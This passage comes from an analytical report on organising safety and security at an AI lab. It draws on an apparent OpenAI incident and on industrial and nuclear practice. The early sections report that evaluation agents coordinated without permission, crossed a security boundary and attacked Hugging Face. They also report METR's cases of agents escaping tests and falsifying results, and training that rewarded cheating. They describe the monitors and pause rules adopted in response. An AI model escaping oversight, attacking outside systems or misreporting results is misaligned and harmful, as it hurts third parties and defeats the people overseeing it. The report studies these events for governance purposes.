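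METR later called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. State governments may also uncover more information. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios.

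### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI concluded that part of the problem was organisational. It acknowledged in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety incident or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take specialists from several teams. The company decided to centralise its incident response and make clear who owns each concern, including alignment concerns.

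OpenAI's main change is to add a misalignment protocol to its existing safety incident plan. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, such as agents trying to get round a boundary or coordinating without permission. It will also specify which teams must respond and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify an outside victim or approve a restart. A clear restart rule might have helped on 7 July if it had required someone to check what other teams had seen.

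OpenAI also changed what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, although the agents had crossed a critical security boundary. Under the 30-minute pause rule from August, the responders would have had to show that the agents had not crossed such a boundary. A plausible explanation like the one they accepted in June would not have been enough.

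The 30 minutes start only when OpenAI pages someone, which it aims to do within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the run. In July, an hour would probably have been soon enough. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message, but the attack on Hugging Face began almost three days later. Faster agents would leave less time to respond. OpenAI said in August that it was building a way to end evaluations if nobody answered a page. By November it was training models without an internet connection and automatically stopping a job if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

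OpenAI's September guidelines on safety documentation for training runs went further in naming owners. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, reports that a run's senior leaders answer directly for its safety case (the structured argument that the run is safe enough) and for the response to any incident. OpenAI intends this to count in their performance reviews. Someone else writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply.

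The safety case then goes to senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. They include research leaders, the chief scientist and a head of 安全. The Chinese word can mean safety or security, so the article doesn't make clear whether the security chief has a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

These arrangements form a strong interface between separate functions. OpenAI has given each run and each incident an owner who has to think about everything that could go wrong with it, but it has not made one executive responsible for theft, misuse and misalignment across the company. One drawback is that the leader of a training run usually has more to gain than anyone else from finishing it, which is presumably why the dissenting report and the vetoes exist.

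### Would one owner have prevented the breach?

OpenAI already had bodies that covered both safety and security. Its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee both appear in its framework of April 2025, more than a year before the breach. The company's governance framework of May 2026 also covered safety incidents, security risks and the allocation of responsibility. So having bodies that dealt with both fields was not enough. Such committees mostly review safeguards and major decisions, and they are poorly placed to handle an alarm. The June alarm came on a Saturday, and staff opened the July incident on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. A single executive in charge of both fields might not have heard about either until Monday.

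Gaps in monitoring may explain the breach as much as divided responsibility does. OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. According to its August statement on pacing, the company had concentrated this monitoring on models in internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning runs because it considered those the most dangerous. It misjudged where the risk lay, and a single owner could easily have made the same mistake.

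The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for and had used the incident to improve the monitoring it applied to old records. The warning would also have come rather late. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had two weeks' notice and an explanation of what the agents were doing, and they let the run continue. They might have done the same after another alarm in July. Monitoring would have helped most when combined with the new rule that doubtful cases must stop.

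A merger would have helped only if important information got stuck between safety and security. OpenAI has not said which team saw the agents in late May, or which department the staff on call in June belonged to. If alignment researchers saw the agents in May and security staff ran the July response, the information had to pass between the two functions, and a common boss could have made that easier. But the June alarm came from a security tool, and the staff who responded learned about the message board. If they worked in security, their own department lost track of that information within eight days. A better handover between shifts or a searchable list of past incidents would fix that without a merger.

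Some of the causes were also outside both fields. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they should have left alone. An executive in charge of safety and security does not normally choose the tasks or decide what training rewards. To deal with those causes, a single owner would also need some authority over research, which is a much larger demand than merging the safety and security departments.

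Security alone probably can't solve the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improved. This supports close cooperation with alignment researchers, but it doesn't establish who should be in charge.

Other companies' experience also makes it harder to blame OpenAI's structure. Axios reported that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had recorded 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies defying users' wishes, escaping from tests or falsifying results. These companies divide responsibility differently, so if similar things happen at all of them, the models and the tests probably matter more than the reporting lines. Structure might still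 affect how soon a company notices a problem and how well it responds.

The incident is therefore stronger evidence for shared alarms, wider monitoring and a habit of stopping when in doubt than for a single department. The better argument for one owner may be that somebody has to decide how much money each risk should get.

### Sharing a budget between two risks

A small calculation shows what one owner could gain or lose. Suppose a lab has 2 units of money to spend on two risks, one with an expected harm of 4 units a year and the other with an expected harm of 1. Spending x on a risk multiplies its expected harm by e^(−x), so each unit of money removes about 63% of the remaining harm.

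If two departments get equal budgets, each spends 1 unit on its own risk. The harm that remains is

4e^(−1) + e^(−1) ≈ 1.84.

One owner could move money to wherever it does more good. If the owner spends x on the larger risk and 2 − x on the smaller, the remaining harm is

4e^(−x) + e^(−(2−x)).

Total harm is lowest when the last bit of money would prevent the same amount of harm whichever risk it is spent on, which means 4e^(−x) = e^(−(2−x)). The solution is x = 1 + ln 2, so the larger risk gets about 1.69 and the smaller one gets 0.31. Total harm then falls to 1.47. But if the owner mistakes the smaller risk for the larger one, the two amounts are swapped and total harm is 3.13.

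| Decision | Spent on larger risk | Spent on smaller risk | Larger risk left | Smaller risk left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.37 | 1.84 |
| Best split | 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| Same split, risks confused | 0.31 | 1.69 | 2.94 | 0.18 | 3.13 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

A correct judgement reduces the loss by 0.37 compared with the equal split, while the mistake increases it by 1.29, about three and a half times as much. An owner who always commits fully to a first guess therefore has to be right at least 78% of the time to beat two departments with equal budgets. That is a fairly demanding standard when nobody has good figures for the chance of a theft or a serious misalignment incident. OpenAI's monitoring shows how the mistake can happen. The company put its best monitoring on the work it thought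 most dangerous, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from elsewhere.

A cautious owner can limit the damage from a wrong guess. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance of having confused the two risks. Budgeting as if the first guess were certainly right would leave 1.89 on average, slightly worse than the equal split. Moving some money back, to about 1.31 and 0.69, would leave 1.75 on average, slightly better than the equal split. So one owner can still improve on fixed budgets, but the gain is small unless that person knows a lot about both risks or listens to people who do.

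The example so far treats the two risks as separate, which leaves out the connections that made one owner attractive in the first place. Suppose the lab could also buy a shared measure, such as tighter access controls, that reduces both risks at once but is only 70% as effective against each, so that spending x on it multiplies both by e^(−0.7x). If the whole budget went on the shared measure, the remaining harm would be

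5e^(−1.4) ≈ 1.23.

That is lower than even the best split of separate spending. But two department heads with 1 unit each, both looking only at their own risk, would each buy a specialised measure, because it would leave 37% of that risk, while spending the same money on the shared measure would leave 50%. The lab would then be back at 1.84.

OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning is probably a shared measure of this sort. It uses a lot of computing power, and several teams rely on its alarms. A single owner could fund it alone. Two department heads could agree to split the cost, and both would be better off than if neither paid. But each would do better still by spending on their own risk while the other paid for it, so someone above them would need to enforce the agreement.

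## What did industrial plants learn when they joined safety engineering and cybersecurity?

Safety engineers and cybersecurity staff in refineries and chemical plants have to protect the same machines, and they have written fairly detailed rules for doing so without undoing each other's work. The rules cover practical questions, such as who may install a software update and when, so a lab can learn more from them than from general advice to "integrate" safety and security. They usually describe how two groups of specialists should work together, and rarely describe a single team.

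### The computer that shuts the plant down

A process plant normally has two sets of computers. The control system runs the process, for example by adjusting a valve to keep the liquid in a tank at the right level. The safety instrumented system acts only when readings become dangerous, shutting down part of the plant. It has its own sensors, computer and valves, so if the control system fails and the tank starts to overfill, the safety system can still close the inlet.

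The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, has separate families of standards for safety and cybersecurity. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Engineers use these two standards to determine how reliable a safety system must be, which they express as one of four safety integrity levels, each ten times as demanding as the one below. Under IEC 62443, which covers cybersecurity, engineers divide a plant's network into zones and control the connections between them.

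The safety standards have only a few clauses on attackers, which the book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* sets out. Under IEC 61508, designers who can reasonably foresee a malicious act should analyse the threat. IEC 61511 goes further by requiring a security risk assessment and access protection on the interface engineers use to change the safety system's program, but it gives no guidance on who should have that access. The chapter discusses giving it to the plant's security guards, since the company already trusts them with the buildings. Guards who patrol in pairs can watch each other, but one may not be able to see what the other is typing.

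The IEC seems content to keep its safety and security standards separate. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027. The IEC draft still refers readers to IEC 62443 for security requirements and to a technical report, TR 63069, for advice on coordinating safety and security.

### Working together without merging

That report, IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), gives 30 pages of guidance on using both families together. Peter Sieber, head of standards at the safety-system maker HIMA, explained its principles in Chemical Processing's *Address Safety And Security In Tandem* (2019). A security failure must not make the safety system less reliable than its safety level requires. Any change to the safety system, including a security fix, needs a review of its effects on safety. Safety work must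 not weaken security, as it would if an engineer plugged an unchecked laptop into the system during an emergency.

The two teams start from the same analysis of the plant's hazards. The safety team drafts its plan and passes it to the security team, which works out how to protect it. They agree on a "security environment", the protected surroundings in which the safety system will operate, and check that their measures will stay compatible for as long as the system is in use. If they can't resolve a conflict, they have to reduce the risk by some means outside the system. In a chemical plant, that might be a mechanical relief valve, which needs no software.

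The strictest separation in a plant is between the control system, which runs the process, and the safety system, which stops it. According to Chemical Processing, many safety experts want different engineers, or even different suppliers, to handle the two. They worry most about a shared fault or a shared manager affecting both. A plant engineer would therefore probably worry more about OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams under a research executive than about a merger of safety with security.

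The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body, asks for closer cooperation between safety and security. Its current guidance dates from 2024 and replaced its *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2017). *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (Bassett, 2025) summarises the guidance as advising plants to add security work to each stage of safety work. Security assessments should take place alongside safety assessments after the risk analysis, after detailed design, before startup, after some operating experience, and after any modification. Everyone involved should be competent in both fields, and incident plans should cover both. The two kinds of assessment remain distinct, and each has its own standard to meet.

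ISA also wants plants to include cyberattacks in their main hazard analysis. Automation World's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Safety Systems* explains that a cyber weakness can make several protections fail at once. A safety team that left attacks to the security department would therefore overestimate how effective its own protections were.

### Patches, passwords and emergency stops

*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* (Menon and Vidalis, 2022) lists about 20 points on which the normal practices of the two fields are liable to clash. Software updates are probably the most familiar. Ten years ago, according to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, engineers knew how to keep phones reasonably secure with monthly patches, while car manufacturers tested cars extensively before sale and then hoped that was enough. A modern safety system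 needs both regular patches and extensive testing. Security staff want to fix a flaw as soon as they learn of it, but safety engineers have to revalidate the system after every change, and they usually can't do that while it is running. A plant meant to operate for a year without interruption can't stop every month to test a patch.

Plants usually keep patches out of the safety system altogether. Engineers surround it with firewalls and other defences that security staff can update freely, and choose internal components that don't need regular patches. In effect, safety engineers can veto changes inside this boundary, while security staff decide what happens outside it. The arrangement is sensible, but it can leave known flaws in the safety system for years, and the plant then depends heavily on the firewalls. An AI lab has a similar problem when an urgent fix to a model makes its earlier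 safety tests out of date.

Passwords cause trouble for a different reason. An operator facing a runaway reaction can't wait for a locked account to reset, but a system without lockouts lets an attacker keep guessing. IEC 61511 suggests a way to protect the system without delaying the operator. It requires access protection where engineers can change the program or switch off alarms, and says that any bypass should leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working. So a plant can restrict changes to the safety system while keeping the process easy to stop. Designers settle this long before any emergency. An intruder in the control room could still press the shutdown button, but the outage, though expensive, usually does no other harm.

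Deciding what should happen when something breaks is harder. An electronic door lock that loses power can fail open to let people escape a fire, or fail closed to keep intruders out. A valve's safe position depends on what it controls. Closing a tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but closing a reactor's coolant supply could cause an explosion. Security staff and safety engineers can also disagree about how to handle an infected computer. Security staff often want to disconnect it at once, or switch it off and restore a backup. Menon and Vidalis point out that other equipment may depend on that computer, so safety engineers want to bring the whole plant to a safe state first. Security staff may also let an attack continue for a while to learn about the attacker or protect something more valuable, whereas safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue.

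Plants can write procedures for the cases they foresee. For the rest, Ian Verhappen argues in Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), every organisation needs a default rule, because an operator in the middle of the night can't phone someone else to decide. One default is to put safety first and rely on the network zones to contain the attack. Another is to put security first and rely on the safety system to protect people, which would probably cause an unplanned outage. A third is to leave the choice to the operator. Verhappen would put safety first. An AI lab has an easier choice than a refinery in most of these cases, because it has no reactor to cool and stopping a training run or an evaluation is usually both the safe option and the secure one.

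Security measures also make a system more complicated, and safety engineers prefer simple systems because they can understand all the ways those systems fail. Encryption takes time and can fail. Some security designs add random delays so that an attacker can't work out a secret key by timing the computer, but safety engineers need to know the longest time a calculation could take. Chemical Processing adds that encrypting messages between safety devices can interfere with how those devices detect errors. The usual remedy is again to put the complicated parts outside the safety system. For example, a server between two firewalls can pass data from the safety system to the rest of the plant. Both teams have to approve this arrangement when they agree on the security environment.

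The general method Menon and Vidalis propose for such conflicts is to decide in favour of one field, then add a layer of protection against the risk this creates for the other. This works well for patches, where the firewall makes up for the missing update. It works less well when the objection is to complexity, because another layer makes the system more complex. They left a case study of the method to future work.

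### The Triton attack

In 2017 intruders reached the safety system of a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Hart Energy reported that the refinery had previously been identified as Petro Rabigh, a complex on the Red Sea coast. The intruders' malware, Triton, could reprogram the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that Triton could make the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to run normally, though no court has tested the allegations.

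According to the indictment, as described in Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the intruders entered the company's office network in May 2017 and then reached an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. The controllers accepted new code only in "program" mode, and on some of them somebody had to turn a physical key to select it. But others were already in program mode. The intruders installed an early version of Triton on one of these, and within minutes the safety system shut down part of the refinery.

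The first shutdown was in June. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later one, said that Schneider attributed the June shutdown to a mechanical failure and missed several red flags. Schneider disputes this in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). It says that it wasn't on site, that the customer removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that they lost their memory when disconnected from power. Its engineers found nothing wrong with the parts and returned them. E&E News, which reconstructed the attack from interviews and unpublished documents, says that Schneider's specialists did run tests at the plant. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone formally diagnosed a fault, but in every account the refinery restarted with the intruders still in its network.

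The attackers came back with an improved version of Triton, which copied itself to more controllers. On 4 August, according to E&E News (7 August, according to Dark Reading), the safety system shut down part of the refinery again. The engineers in the control room had seen nothing unusual on their screens. This time investigators searched more widely and found strange traffic from the office network, a badly configured firewall and Triton itself. At least six controllers had the malware, and the plant stayed down for more than a week. In the worst case, according to Gutmanis, the refinery could have released toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

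The discovery depended partly on luck. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in Triton, which the safety controllers detected as an anomaly. Such checks can catch a clumsy attacker, but a version of Triton without those bugs might have gone unnoticed in the controllers until the plant needed them.

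Schneider's laboratory had asked a safety question, whether the controllers worked, and found that they did. A security investigator would have asked why a working controller had shut down a refinery, and tried to copy its memory before anyone cut the power. OpenAI's responders made a related mistake in June 2026, when they found an explanation for an alarm and let the run continue. A rule requiring staff to treat every unexplained shutdown as a possible intrusion would have helped in Saudi Arabia, and a plant could adopt it without merging departments.

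Some evidence also supports defining responsibility for security more clearly. The refinery's antivirus software had flagged a password-stealing tool, but the intruders stayed in the network. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly defined which team was responsible for making sure the security controls were in place and working. Safety controllers usually belonged to engineers, whom security teams did not supervise. Someone in charge of both groups could have assigned that responsibility, but the groups could also have done so in a written agreement.

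Many of the FBI's recommendations are simple, such as locking the cabinets that hold the controllers, keeping safety systems on isolated networks, sending data out through one-way links, and displaying an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. The key on a safety controller is a security device, but engineers usually turn it during maintenance. If they leave it in the wrong position, the security department may never know.

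### Adding attackers to the risk calculation

Plant engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable a safety system must be. For each possible cause of an accident, they estimate how often it will occur and multiply that by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Then they add up the results. If the total is higher than the accident rate they are willing to tolerate, the safety system must be reliable enough to bring it down to that rate.

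Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, extended this method to cyberattacks and called the result CLOPA. Their example is a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. The tolerable rate is one overflow in a million years. The control system fails about once in ten years. When it does, the dike around the tank fails to contain the spill 1 time in 100, and operators fail to step in 1 time in 10. Without a safety system, this cause alone would produce

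0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 overflows a year,

or 100 in a million years. Other causes add another 13. To get from 113 down to 1, the safety system has to reduce the risk by a factor of 113, so it may fail at most 1 time in 113 when the plant needs it.

That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In many plants the control system and the safety system exchange data, and an attacker who takes over one can use the connection to reach the other. Tantawy and colleagues therefore add two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker defeats the safety system directly, and *b* the chance that an attacker who already controls the control system gets across the connection. If *s* is the highest acceptable chance that the safety system fails because of an ordinary fault, then

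s ≤ [T − γ₁a − γ₂b(1 − a)] / [γ₃(1 − a) − γ₂b(1 − a)].

Here T is the tolerable accident rate. The top line subtracts the accidents that attacks on the safety system would cause, leaving the allowance for ordinary faults. In the bottom line, γ₃ is the plant's accident rate if the safety system always broke down. γ₁ is the accident rate if direct attacks on the safety system always succeeded, and γ₂ is the rate of accidents from attacks through the control system if the connection offered no resistance. For the reactor, in accidents per million years, T is 1, γ₁ is about 148.7, γ₂ is 7.6 and γ₃ is 117.

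If nobody can hack the safety system, *a* and *b* are both zero and the required factor is 117. This is slightly higher than 113 because attackers can still disable the control system, and the safety system then has to act more often.

Tantawy and colleagues chose a more realistic design target of 0.003 for *a* and 0.0426 for *b*. Attacks then account for about 0.77 of the one accident the plant can tolerate in a million years. That leaves 0.23 for ordinary faults, so the safety system has to reduce risk by a factor of 500.

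Engineers who ignored attacks and built for a factor of 113 would get about 1.8 accidents in a million years instead of 1. That is a serious miss, though smaller than the gap between 113 and 500 suggests. Both factors fall within the same safety integrity level, which covers 100 to 1,000.

In the example, engineers then produce a design with a factor of 600, but a security review puts *a* at 0.004 and *b* at 0.03. The required factor is now about 650, so the design fails, and the engineers have to improve its reliability or its security and check again. The safety team can't finish its calculation without the security team's figures, and those figures depend on the design the safety team has chosen. The two teams therefore have to exchange results several times, which they can do without reporting to the same boss.

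| Assumption about attacks | *a* | *b* | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | – | – | 113 |
| Safety system impossible to hack | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| Design target | 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 |
| After the security review | 0.004 | 0.03 | about 650 |
| Design target with a higher *a* | 0.004 | 0.0426 | about 1,400 |
| Design target with a higher *a* still | 0.005 | 0.0426 | impossible |

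The last two rows apply the same formula to slightly worse guesses. If the chance of a successful direct attack is 4 in 1,000 instead of 3, the required factor almost triples. At 5 in 1,000, no safety system is reliable enough. The method's weak point is that nobody can estimate an attacker's chances that precisely. Tantawy and colleagues based their figures for the control system on attempts to break into a real test installation at Qatar University and on a public database of software flaws. They chose 3 in 1,000 for the safety system because it seemed reasonable, and they acknowledge that researchers still dispute how to calculate such probabilities.

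More testing would help only a little, because the likelihood of a successful attack doesn't depend on the equipment alone. Menon and Vidalis note that an attacker has more reason to try when the damage or the profit would be greater, so likelihood and consequence are linked. The chance of success may also rise suddenly if someone publishes a flaw.

CLOPA also assumes that an attack does not affect the other layers of protection. The reactor calculation relies on operators to step in 9 times out of 10, but at Petro Rabigh the people in the control room saw nothing wrong. If an attacker hides the rising level from the operators, they no longer provide that tenfold reduction in risk.

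The formula is more convincing as a way to set a limit. In the reactor example, if a direct attack has more than about a 0.7% chance of success, the safety system will miss its target even if it never breaks down by itself, so adding sensors or spare processors can't fix the problem. A lab could set a similar limit for misuse. If it would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year but theft alone creates a 2% chance, it can't meet its target by improving its filters.

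### Do joint teams have fewer accidents?

Walkington and Sugavanam (2019), both of the automation company ABB, argue for managing safety and security together in *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security*. They observe that the standards for each require much the same things, including a management system, trained staff and regular audits, and they expect a combined process to cost less and work better. It would also identify security requirements before the design is complete, when engineers can still meet them fairly cheaply.

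This argument is reasonable, but it rests on experience and on the similarity between the two standards. It doesn't compare accidents or break-ins at plants with joint teams to those at plants with separate ones, and neither do the advice from IEC and ISA, the list of conflicts or the CLOPA example. Triton is evidence of what can go wrong when responsibility is unclear, but it was one attack on one company and can't show how a merged department would have done.

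Such a comparison would be difficult because attacks on safety systems are rare and companies often don't disclose them. Researchers could learn more quickly from events that happen every year, by measuring how many unexplained shutdowns staff checked for an intruder, how long known flaws went unfixed, and how many security changes went ahead without a safety review. If joint teams work better, they should do better on all of these measures well before anyone can see a difference in the number of explosions.

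## How does the nuclear sector connect its safety and security functions?

The nuclear industry connects safety and security both inside each power plant and among the national authorities that regulate it. Inside the plant, the IAEA recommends a single chain of command for both. Countries disagree about whether to merge the authorities, and those that have done so still need rules to keep safety measures from undermining security and vice versa.

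### Where the two functions help and hinder each other

Much of a nuclear plant protects against both accidents and attackers. INSAG-24, a 2010 IAEA report, gives the containment building as an example. Its steel and reinforced concrete hold radioactive material in after an accident and shield the reactor from an assault. Engineers design safety systems to keep working if any one set of equipment fails, so an attacker has to disable several targets to cause a release. Access controls keep intruders out and keep unqualified workers away from radiation and vital equipment. In an emergency, the access records can show whether everyone has left.

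Other measures help one function at the expense of the other. A barrier that delays attackers can also delay the fire brigade or block an escape route. Guards may take up firing positions from which their bullets could hit safety equipment or make it too dangerous to reach. Heavy bunkers get in the way of routine maintenance. During an attack, guards may shut operators out of rooms they need to enter to keep the reactor safe. Safety work causes problems for security too. Electricians who cut the power to an area for maintenance may also switch off its surveillance cameras.

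Secrecy can also clash with the need to warn other plants about faults. The IAEA expects specialists from both fields to find specific solutions to most of these conflicts. If they can't, it advises choosing the option that minimises the overall risk to the public. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because it means comparing the chance of a fire with the chance of an attack, and nobody has good figures for the second. Somebody therefore has to make a judgement, which is one reason to have a single chain of command.

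### What the state, the regulator and the operator each do

The state passes the laws, appoints one or more independent regulators, sets the rules on confidential information and checks that staff are trustworthy. It also decides how strong an attacker the plant must withstand. This "design basis threat" describes the attackers' numbers, weapons and explosives, and any help from an insider. The state decides this because it has intelligence about terrorists that a power company doesn't. If a stronger force attacks, the state has to send reinforcements and may have to retake the plant.

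The regulator sets requirements for both safety and security, issues licences, inspects plants and punishes violations. The operator is mainly responsible for both, although its security duty may stop at the design basis threat.

The IAEA wants each operator to have one command centre for accidents and attacks, and to practise for both together. In one suggested exercise, intruders enter the plant and try to cause an accident. Security staff lead at first, but safety staff soon have to deal with whatever the intruders have damaged. Outside police and soldiers should normally consult the operator before acting on the site, since they may not know which equipment keeps the reactor safe. For emergencies that leave no time to consult, the IAEA recommends agreeing procedures beforehand.

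### From two cultures to one

In 2023 the IAEA's advisers on safety and on security published a joint report, *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, which gives their own opinions and not necessarily the agency's. They go further than INSAG-24 by calling for a single integrated culture, meaning shared attitudes and habits that lead staff to take both safety and security risks seriously.

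International work on nuclear safety developed well before work on security. The main safety treaties followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986, whereas the agency began its series of security guidance only in 2006. The advisers think a separate security culture was "necessary and useful" while countries were strengthening security, but that the time has come to bring it together with safety culture.

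They also want a common glossary, more training of each group by the other, and eventually a common process for writing the agency's safety standards and security guidance. Five committees and a commission support the safety standards, while one committee supports the security guidance. In 2009, a task force proposed merging the two series as a long-term aim. This hadn't happened by 2023, which suggests that merging them is hard even for an organisation that favours integration.

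| Part of the system | 2010 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Plant management | One management structure for both | One leadership for both |
| Culture | Two cultures, both promoted by management | One integrated culture |
| Written standards | Separate but consistent | One process for writing them, in the long run |
| Specialists | Separate, but they review decisions together | Separate, but they also train each other |
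| National regulators | One or two; if two, they must consult each other | One or two; if two, they must cooperate |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Outside the regulator | Outside the regulator |

The two reports differ less than the phrase "one integrated culture" suggests. Elsewhere in the 2023 report, the advisers ask only for a "strongly coordinated" culture and describe a joint one as a possible long-term goal. Neither report recommends merging safety and security specialists into a single department, which would be much harder to agree on than a shared culture.

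The advisers' account of why separation was once useful may matter for AI labs. If a younger field needs its own identity to become strong, a lab that merges safety and security too early could hold back the weaker function. In many labs, that might be the work on misalignment, whose methods are newer than those of computer security.

### One regulator or two

According to the 2023 report, Canada, Sweden, Britain and the United States each have one organisation that regulates nuclear safety, security and safeguards (checks that nuclear material doesn't go into weapons). Australia and France each have one regulator for safety and another for security and the control of nuclear material. The advisers observe that more countries are setting up single regulators, and they think the work may be easier if the staff belong to one organisation. They don't expect a single regulator to have its own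 police force, so it would still depend on outside agencies for part of its security work.

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation absorbed the regulator for civil nuclear security. Some of its current rules appear in *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), a report by WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators. Under one rule, responders should treat an event as "cause agnostic" until they have confirmed what started it. This means considering sabotage from the beginning, even if a fire or a failed pump looks like an accident. The Saudi refinery hit by Triton did not follow this practice after its first shutdown.

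Under another British rule, locks and other security equipment should fail in a secure way, but only where this doesn't harm nuclear safety. A merged regulator is well placed to write rules like these because it employs both safety and security specialists. But two separate regulators could agree on the same rules, and WENRA's advice also draws on Finnish and German guidance.

There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the British merger made plants safer or more secure, or even helped inspectors settle conflicts sooner. The closest evidence on single regulators is a set of national accounts from a 2018 meeting of more than 120 people from 64 countries, summarised in the IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*. Participants from some countries with one regulator reported that safety and security experts both helped to write every regulatory guide, and that this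 "one organization — one culture" approach prevented conflicting rules. Others warned that staff could work in isolation inside a single regulator just as in separate ones. The IAEA didn't present these views as a consensus.

Participants also described a problem that arises when a regulator sets detailed rules for one field, typically security, and broad goals for the other. A plant may then develop two different methods for much the same task. Merging the two groups of inspectors wouldn't change that unless someone also rewrote the rules.

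These accounts show what can go wrong, but they're weak evidence about which arrangement is best. Officials were mostly describing their own systems, and few would volunteer that a recent reorganisation had achieved nothing. The accounts also don't show what happens to the weaker function's budget after a merger. A combined office at the US Department of Energy is a better case for studying that.

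### How the American interface rule works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates both safety and security, but it still has a rule on how power plants should connect the two. It adopted the rule in March 2009 as part of the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), a set of security rules that built on orders it had issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. (It kept some of its other post-2001 measures secret before the Fukushima accident of 2011.)

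Under the NRC's *§ 73.58 Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), a plant must assess whether a change could harm safety, security or the site's emergency plan before making it. This applies to building work, maintenance, new procedures, different duties for guards or operators, and new limits on access. It also covers unplanned changes, such as an urgent repair.

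If the plant finds a possible conflict between safety and security, it must tell the appropriate staff and then either reduce the harm or compensate for it, so that both still meet the NRC's requirements and the plant's licence conditions.

The rule connects safety and security however the plant is organised. It doesn't require a joint department or a shared budget, and it lets the plant decide who carries out the assessment.

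Under the IAEA's advice in INSAG-24, specialists facing an unavoidable conflict between safety and security look for the lowest overall risk. The American rule instead requires each function to meet its own legal minimum, even if letting one fall short would lower the total risk. Nobody needs to estimate the chance of an attack to apply these minimums, but they can rule out the better trade-off.

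### A locked gate on an emergency route

Suppose a plant's security manager wants to put a locked steel gate in the corridor to a pump room. In a drill, mock intruders reached the room 4 minutes after the alarm, but guards needed 5. The gate would delay intruders by 3 minutes, so the guards would get there first.

The plant has to assess the gate before anyone installs it. The operations staff point out that if the cooling system fails, an operator has 10 minutes to reach the pump room and open a valve by hand. This now takes 7 minutes, and an electronic lock that opens with a staff badge would raise it to 7.5, still within the limit. But cooling may fail because the plant has lost power, and the lock would then stay shut. Waiting for a guard with a key would add 4 minutes to the original 7, so the operator would open the valve a minute too late.

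The gate is dangerous only in a power failure, which is also when the operator is most likely to need the valve. A reviewer who tested the gate with the power on would have missed the danger.

The plant now has to tell the people affected: the control room, the guards, the fire brigade and whoever maintains the emergency plan. Together they look for a remedy. WENRA suggests giving electrically controlled doors a mechanical backup, so the plant could fit a lock that also opens with an ordinary key and keep that key in the control room. Fetching and using the key would add 1 minute.

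| Arrangement | Time for the operator to open the valve (limit: 10 minutes) | Time for intruders to reach the room (guards arrive after 5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 7 | 4 |
| Badge lock, power on | 7.5 | 7 |
| Badge lock, power off | 11 | 7 |
| Lock with a mechanical key | 8 | 7 |

With the mechanical key, the gate passes both tests. But the security staff have to check this fix too, because a disloyal employee could take the key. They might put the key in a sealed box that sounds an alarm when opened. The fire brigade may also want a bar, fitted with its own alarm, that opens the gate from the inside so that nobody is trapped in the pump room. If the new lock arrives late, the plant could leave the gate open and post a guard beside it.

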